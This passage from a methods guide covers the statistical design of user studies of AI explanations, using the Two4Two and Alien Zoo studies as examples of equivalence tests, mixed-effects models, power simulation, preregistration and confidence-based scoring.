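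To support a claim of equality, researchers need an equivalence test. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes the usual procedure, two one-sided tests. The researcher first chooses the largest difference that would be too small to matter, say 5 points in either direction. One test checks whether the data rule out an advantage of more than 5 points, and the other checks the same for a disadvantage. If both are significant, the researcher can call the displays equivalent for practical purposes. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the limits leads to the same decision.

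With a standard deviation of 20 points, the 90% interval for the difference between counterfactuals and the grid runs from about −2 to 9.4. This result is inconclusive. The difference is not significant because the interval includes 0, and the result does not establish equivalence within 5 points because the interval extends beyond 5. With limits of 10 points, the displays would count as equivalent, so the designer has to choose and justify the limits before seeing the data. Establishing equivalence within 5 points would take about 274 people per group, even if the true difference were zero.

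Even a very high p-value doesn't show that two groups performed equally well. For the shape of the blocks, Sixt and colleagues report a corrected p-value of 1, with 90.3% correct in the counterfactual group and 93.0% in the grid group. The 90% interval for the difference runs from about 11 points worse with counterfactuals to 5 points better.

### Many answers from one person, many people with one model

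Five answers from one person contain less information than one answer from each of five people, because some people are more perceptive than others and some say "relevant" more readily. Mixed-effects models take this into account by estimating how much people vary. Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, recommend combining them with signal detection theory instead of averaging each person's judgments first. For Two4Two, a simple version would be

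$$P(\text{"relevant"}) = \Phi\,(b_0 + b_1 R + b_2 G + b_3 R G + u_i)$$

Φ, the inverse of *z*, turns the sum into a probability. *R* is ½ for a relevant feature and −½ for an irrelevant one, and *G* is 0 for the grid and 1 for counterfactuals. *u_i* is person *i*'s readiness to say "relevant".

*b*₁ is sensitivity with the grid, and *b*₃ is how much counterfactuals change it. *b*₂ is how much counterfactuals increase people's tendency to say "relevant", and *b*₀ is the grid group's criterion with the sign reversed. Without *u_i*, the pooled rates give *b*₁ = 1.78, *b*₃ = 0.23, *b*₂ = 0.40 and *b*₀ = −0.07. With the raw answers, researchers could estimate the whole model at once and also let sensitivity vary from person to person.

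Researchers usually estimate the power of such models by simulation. They invent data with a plausible effect and plausible differences between people, run the planned analysis, repeat this perhaps a thousand times and count how often the result is significant. Kumle, Võ and Draschkow (2021), in *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models*, explain how to take these values from published data and how to work out the number of stimuli as well as participants.

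The number of trained models matters for the same reason as the number of participants. All 240 people in the Two4Two study saw material about one classifier, and retraining it on the same pictures might have produced clearer or more confusing explanations. More participants would make the result for that classifier more precise, but wouldn't show whether it holds for others.

Suppose an explanation raises detection of a bias from 60% to 80% on average across many models, but the benefit varies between models with a standard deviation of 10 points. A researcher who wants to know the average benefit could divide the participants in several ways:

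| Models tested | People per group, in total | Standard error of the average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 11 points |
| 1 | 2,000 | 10 points |
| 10 | 200 | 5.5 points |

Recruiting ten times as many people for one model hardly reduces the error, whereas dividing the original 200 people among ten models halves it. With only one model, the researcher also can't estimate how much the benefit varies between models, so the usual confidence interval leaves out this uncertainty. Training new models on the same data is enough to test whether a result depends on one training run, but a general claim about finding biases also requires models with different biases.

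The same applies to features. With only five, it is safer to give each its own coefficient and limit the conclusion to those five than to treat them as a sample of all possible features.

### A sample size from earlier data

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023), in *For Better or Worse*, used the Alien Zoo again to compare "upward" counterfactuals, which show a better meal than the one the participant chose, with "downward" ones, which show a worse meal. For each choice, one group saw an upward counterfactual, another saw a downward one, and a third saw one of each. A control group saw only its own past choices.

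The researchers chose the sample size by simulating the new study with data from their earlier experiment, which had the easier feeding rule. They found that 40 people per group would give more than 85% power, and recruited 161 people. The earlier data were a realistic guide to how much players' results would vary because the new study reused the same decision tree.

After quality checks, 158 people remained. Players shown upward counterfactuals had significantly larger packs than the control group from the fourth meal onwards, and by the end they did better than both other groups. Players shown downward counterfactuals did not differ significantly from the control group, a result that Kuhl and colleagues rightly treat with caution.

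Their mixed-effects model allowed some players to have larger packs than others throughout the game. It didn't allow packs to grow at different rates for players in the same group, even though everyone started with 20 shubs and differences in pack size could only develop during play. A model with a separate growth rate for each player would probably have given wider confidence intervals. Both studies also used the same tree, so their results are about the same model.

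On the question closest to bias discovery, which plants mattered and which did not, the control group appeared to know the most, although it had seen no explanations. It averaged 6.7 correct answers out of ten, compared with 6.6 for the upward group, 6.0 for the mixed group and 5.2 for the downward group. The researchers suggest this happened because they dropped "I do not know" answers, which were relatively common in the control group, leaving only its most knowledgeable and confident members. The control group's average also has about twice the standard error of the upward group's (0.55 and 0.26), as one would expect if it came from far fewer people.

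Suppose 10 of 40 control participants answer and average 6.7, while the other 30 say they don't know. If the researcher gives those 30 the score they would get by guessing, which is 5, the group's average falls to 5.4. Offering "I don't know" is useful because it discourages guessing, but the researcher has to count it as not having found the answer.

The sample size also suited the game better than this question. In the earlier experiment with the same tree, players with and without counterfactuals had classified the plants about equally well, so there was little reason to expect 40 people per group to reveal a difference. A designer should calculate the sample size for the outcome that will test the main claim.

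### What to fix before collecting data

How researchers score "I do not know" is one of many decisions that can change a result. If they make these decisions after seeing the answers, they may unintentionally choose the options that favour their explanation. If they test each of five features separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false success is 23%, assuming the tests are independent. For a single test, checking the results after each of five batches of participants and stopping as soon as they are significant raises the risk from 5% to about 14%. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a set of reporting guidelines for AI evaluations, therefore calls for researchers to report which analyses they specified in advance and how they handled multiple comparisons and early stopping.

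Preregistration means publishing these decisions, with a date, before collecting data. For a study of the colour bias in Two4Two, the main entries might be:

| Decision | Entry |
|---|---|
| Main outcome | Share of people who call colour relevant |
| Answer key | Legs, colour and shape relevant; background irrelevant; posture not scored |
| Smallest difference that matters | 15 percentage points |
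| Sample | 152 people per group, with no analysis until all have finished |
| Exclusions | Only people who fail the shared comprehension tests, before assignment to a group |
| Missing answers | "I do not know" counts as not finding the bias |
| Main test | Two-sided comparison of two proportions at the 5% level |
| Written answers | Attached scoring rubric, with two coders who don't know the groups |

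Sixt and colleagues preregistered both of their studies and printed the documents in full. These specified in advance the hypotheses, answer key, sample sizes, automatic exclusions and statistical tests. They give no reason for choosing 50 and 240 participants, and the preregistration form did not require one. Preregistration can therefore stop researchers from adjusting the sample size later, but it does not ensure that the sample is large enough.

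The researchers published their plans, so readers can see where the analysis departed from them. For the first study, they planned one-sided tests of whether colour and shape were harder to find than leg position, but reported two-sided ones. This made the tests stricter but changed nothing important. The p-value for shape was 0.30, and a one-sided test would have lowered it to about 0.15, still far above the planned threshold of 0.025. In the second study, they added an unplanned correction for making two comparisons, which also made a false positive less likely.

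The unplanned tests for individual features matter more because they produced the main evidence that counterfactuals help people find the colour bias. Confirming that finding would require a new study with colour as its registered main outcome.

The exclusions are the least satisfactory part. The researchers planned to exclude people who had passed the automatic checks only if their written answers revealed a serious misunderstanding. This plan allowed the 48 later exclusions but didn't define a serious misunderstanding. The researchers also promised to report such exclusions in detail in the appendix, but they didn't. Registering a list of example answers, each marked "keep" or "exclude", would have left less to judgment.

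### Asking how sure people are

A yes-or-no score treats a guess and a firm belief alike. If two participants wrongly say that a classifier uses the background, the one who is guessing will probably check before acting, while the one who is certain may spend weeks collecting new pictures to remove a bias that doesn't exist. In the Two4Two study, 71 people wrote that they were unsure about their answers, but the relevance scores can't reflect this.

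The simplest solution is to replace the two answers with four: certainly relevant, probably relevant, probably irrelevant and certainly irrelevant. Researchers can then calculate hits and false alarms at three different thresholds. Suppose that 100 ratings of relevant features divide 40, 30, 20 and 10 among these answers, and 100 ratings of irrelevant features divide 10, 20, 30 and 40:

| Answers counted as "relevant" | Hits | False alarms | *d′* |
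|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly relevant | 40% | 10% | 1.03 |
| Certainly or probably relevant | 70% | 30% | 1.05 |
| All except certainly irrelevant | 90% | 60% | 1.03 |

Sensitivity is nearly the same at every threshold. This supports an assumption behind *d′*, that the evidence varies equally for relevant and irrelevant features. Yes-or-no answers can't test this assumption. If sensitivity had differed widely between thresholds, the researchers would have needed another measure of it. The mixed-effects model can also handle graded answers. *Metacognition for Spelling in Higher Education Students with Dyslexia* used it for answers with three levels of certainty, estimating two thresholds instead of one.

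To measure the harm from confident mistakes, researchers can ask for a probability. The participant says how likely it is, from 0% to 100%, that the model uses a feature, and the researcher calculates

$$\text{penalty} = (p - o)^2$$

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the model uses the feature and 0 if it doesn't. This is known as the Brier score. Someone who gives an irrelevant feature 60% receives a penalty of 0.36, and someone who gives it 90% receives 0.81. Answering 50% every time earns 0.25.

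Suppose that two explanations each lead people to the right answer 70% of the time. With the first, people are 80% confident in their answer when they are right and only 60% confident when they are wrong, which gives an average penalty of 0.14. With the second, they are 90% confident whether they are right or wrong, which gives an average penalty of 0.25, the same as answering 50% every time. The first explanation is clearly better, although the percentage of correct answers is the same for both.

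When participants write their own hypotheses, the designer can ask for the probability that each one is true and report how many people in each group were at least 80% sure of a false hypothesis. The designer can also check whether people are surer when they are right. *Response Time as a Proxy for Decision Confidence* tests this in perception experiments with a mixed-effects model that predicts whether each answer is correct from the person's confidence. If confidence doesn't predict correctness in a bias-discovery study, users of the explanation can't rely on their confidence to decide which hypotheses to check first.
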